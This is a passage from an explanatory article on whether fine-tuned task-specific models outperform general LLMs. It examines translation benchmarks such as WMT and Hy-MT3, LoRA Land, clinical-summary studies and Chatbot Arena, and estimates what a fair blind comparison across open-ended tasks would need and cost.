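| Model | Overall human rating | Texts with a terminology error |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 (30 billion parameters) | 89.6 | 0.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 0.54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.6 | 0.27% |
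| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.3 | 0.54% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 83.4 | 1.15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.2 | 0.81% |

One would expect a specialist model to win at this task, because a game must use the same name for the same sword throughout and a broken formatting tag can crash the program. Hy-MT3 beat general models of a similar size by about 6 points, a large lead, and matched much larger ones.

Its 0.9-point lead over Gemini is much less certain. *Hy-MT3* doesn't report a margin of error for this test or how many raters and texts it used. In a separate test in the same report, ten annotators each scored 651 translations, and the average variance between their scores for one translation was 286. If different raters scored the two models and their scores varied that much, a study would need about 5,500 texts to detect a 0.9-point lead reliably. It would need fewer if the same rater scored both models,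 because the rater's strictness would cancel out.

The team behind the game Honor of Kings also worked with the developers on both the training data and the evaluation. That is reasonable for a company choosing a model for its own games, but it makes the result weaker evidence about other studios' games, whose vocabulary and style Hy-MT3 may handle less well.

Automatic scores on the WMT26 texts are less favourable to Hy-MT3, at least by its developers' own metric, which averages the scores of two LLM judges. Hy-MT3 scored 85.6, against 89.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 89.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, both of which reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges. With GEMBA, which here used an OpenAI judge, Hy-MT3's 81.1 was almost level with GPT-6.1 Sol's 81.7 and Claude's 81.3. Depending on the judge, an evaluator could conclude that general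 models are clearly better or only negligibly better.

### Large comparisons without raters

Fine-tuned models often win when a task has an answer key. LoRA Land, a 2024 study by Predibase, fine-tuned ten small open models on each of 31 tasks. The resulting 310 models scored an average of 10 points higher than GPT-4. Predibase sells fine-tuning, but other researchers have had similar results with classification. In 2024, Bucher and Martini found that small fine-tuned models were significantly better than prompted general LLMs at sorting texts by sentiment, emotion or political position. In 2025, von der Heyde and colleagues had several LLMs sort German survey answers by topic, and only a fine-tuned one performed satisfactorily.

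These studies cover a wider range of tasks than WMT. Their results are also convincing for classification, because a script can reliably check whether a model put an answer in the right category. Fine-tuning helps with such tasks partly because it teaches a model how the researchers distinguish between, say, "the economy" and "unemployment", which a general LLM has to infer from the prompt.

There is no such line to learn when writing a letter to a landlord. Fine-tuning could still teach a model the charity's preferred style, or which facts its caseworkers always include. But an automatic comparison would usually measure this by similarity to existing letters, which would favour the fine-tuned model whether or not its letters were better. The classification results are therefore poor evidence about open-ended answers, and we can't assume that LoRA Land's average applies to them.

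### Experts and public votes

In the best-known study of doctors judging open-ended medical summaries, Van Veen and colleagues (2024) adapted eight LLMs to four kinds of clinical text, including radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients. They used automatic metrics, not doctors, to compare fine-tuning with giving the model examples in the prompt. Ten physicians then compared the best model's summaries with those by medical experts, and judged the model's summary equally good in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

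GPT-4 with examples in its prompt scored best on the automatic metrics. The physicians' preferences show that a general LLM can write good clinical summaries, but the physicians didn't judge any fine-tuned model. If automatic metrics misjudge fine-tuned models here, as they have in translation and news, GPT-4 may have been the wrong finalist. But earlier metrics mostly overrated fine-tuned models, which if anything makes GPT-4's win more impressive.

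Later expert studies also left out task-specific models. In GDPval, professionals compared work by general LLMs with work by other professionals, and in *CQA-EVAL*, physicians assessed answers by doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Researchers in these fields mainly wanted to know whether a model could do a person's job, so human experts were the natural comparison.

Chatbot Arena has far more votes than any of these studies, but it is unsuitable for task-specific models because its visitors type whatever they like. A model that only writes letters to landlords would lose votes on poems and Python scripts, so its rating would not measure the quality of its letters. The site could compare fine-tuned and general models on housing requests alone, but few visitors would send any.

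WMT has also started a multilingual instruction task that goes beyond translation to test how well LLMs follow instructions in different languages. Its 2025 round included open-ended generation, and people judged the answers to every part of the test that had no definitive answer. The evaluation could one day include task-specific models, since it already has fixed tasks and human judgements.

### What is still missing

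Set against the five requirements, each of these comparisons falls short in at least one respect.

| Comparison | Task-specific and general models | Tasks | Open-ended answers | Blind raters | Enough labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against FLAN and T0 models | No, all were general | Many | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for a large lead |
| News summaries | Yes | One | Partly | Yes | For large leads only |
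| WMT25 | Yes, but most specialists came from LLMs | One | Partly | Yes | Yes, but one rater for some languages |
| WMT26 | Yes, with some systems hard to classify | One, with varied instructions | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA Land | Yes | 31 | Few | No raters | None |
| Clinical summaries | Only in the automatic stage | Four | Partly | Yes | For large leads only |
| Chatbot Arena | Almost all general | Many | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

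Translation meets most of the requirements, and raters there have usually preferred the best general LLMs to small specialist models. This may not hold for other tasks. General LLMs are trained on enormous amounts of text in many languages, which gives them much of what they need to translate. Their training data includes much less of what a particular charity, law firm or game studio considers good writing, and Hy-MT3's results suggest that fine-tuning can still help there.

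None of these studies had blind raters compare task-specific models with general LLMs across a wide range of open-ended tasks. The price of labels doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Suppose researchers chose 20 kinds of short everyday writing, such as complaint letters and product descriptions, and compared one fine-tuned model with one general LLM on each. They would need about 63,000 comparisons to detect a 55% win rate on every task with raters who err a quarter of the time, which is fewer labels than WMT25 collected. At 40 cents each, the comparisons would cost about $25,000.

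The researchers would also need 20 good fine-tuned models. LoRA Land shows that training many small models is feasible, but each one needs thousands of examples worth imitating, and the news studies show the effect of training on poor ones. If raters preferred the general model, critics could blame poor training data or a badly chosen base model. A fair study might let outside teams build the fine-tuned models, as WMT does, and have raters judge the training examples too.

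Even this study would cover only the kinds of request common enough for someone to have collected examples. Many of the real requests Yang and colleagues described fit no category or ask for several things at once. The tenant may want a letter, an explanation of her rights and a list of what to photograph in one message. Nobody has fine-tuned a model for that combination, so raters have no specialist model to compare with a general LLM on such requests.
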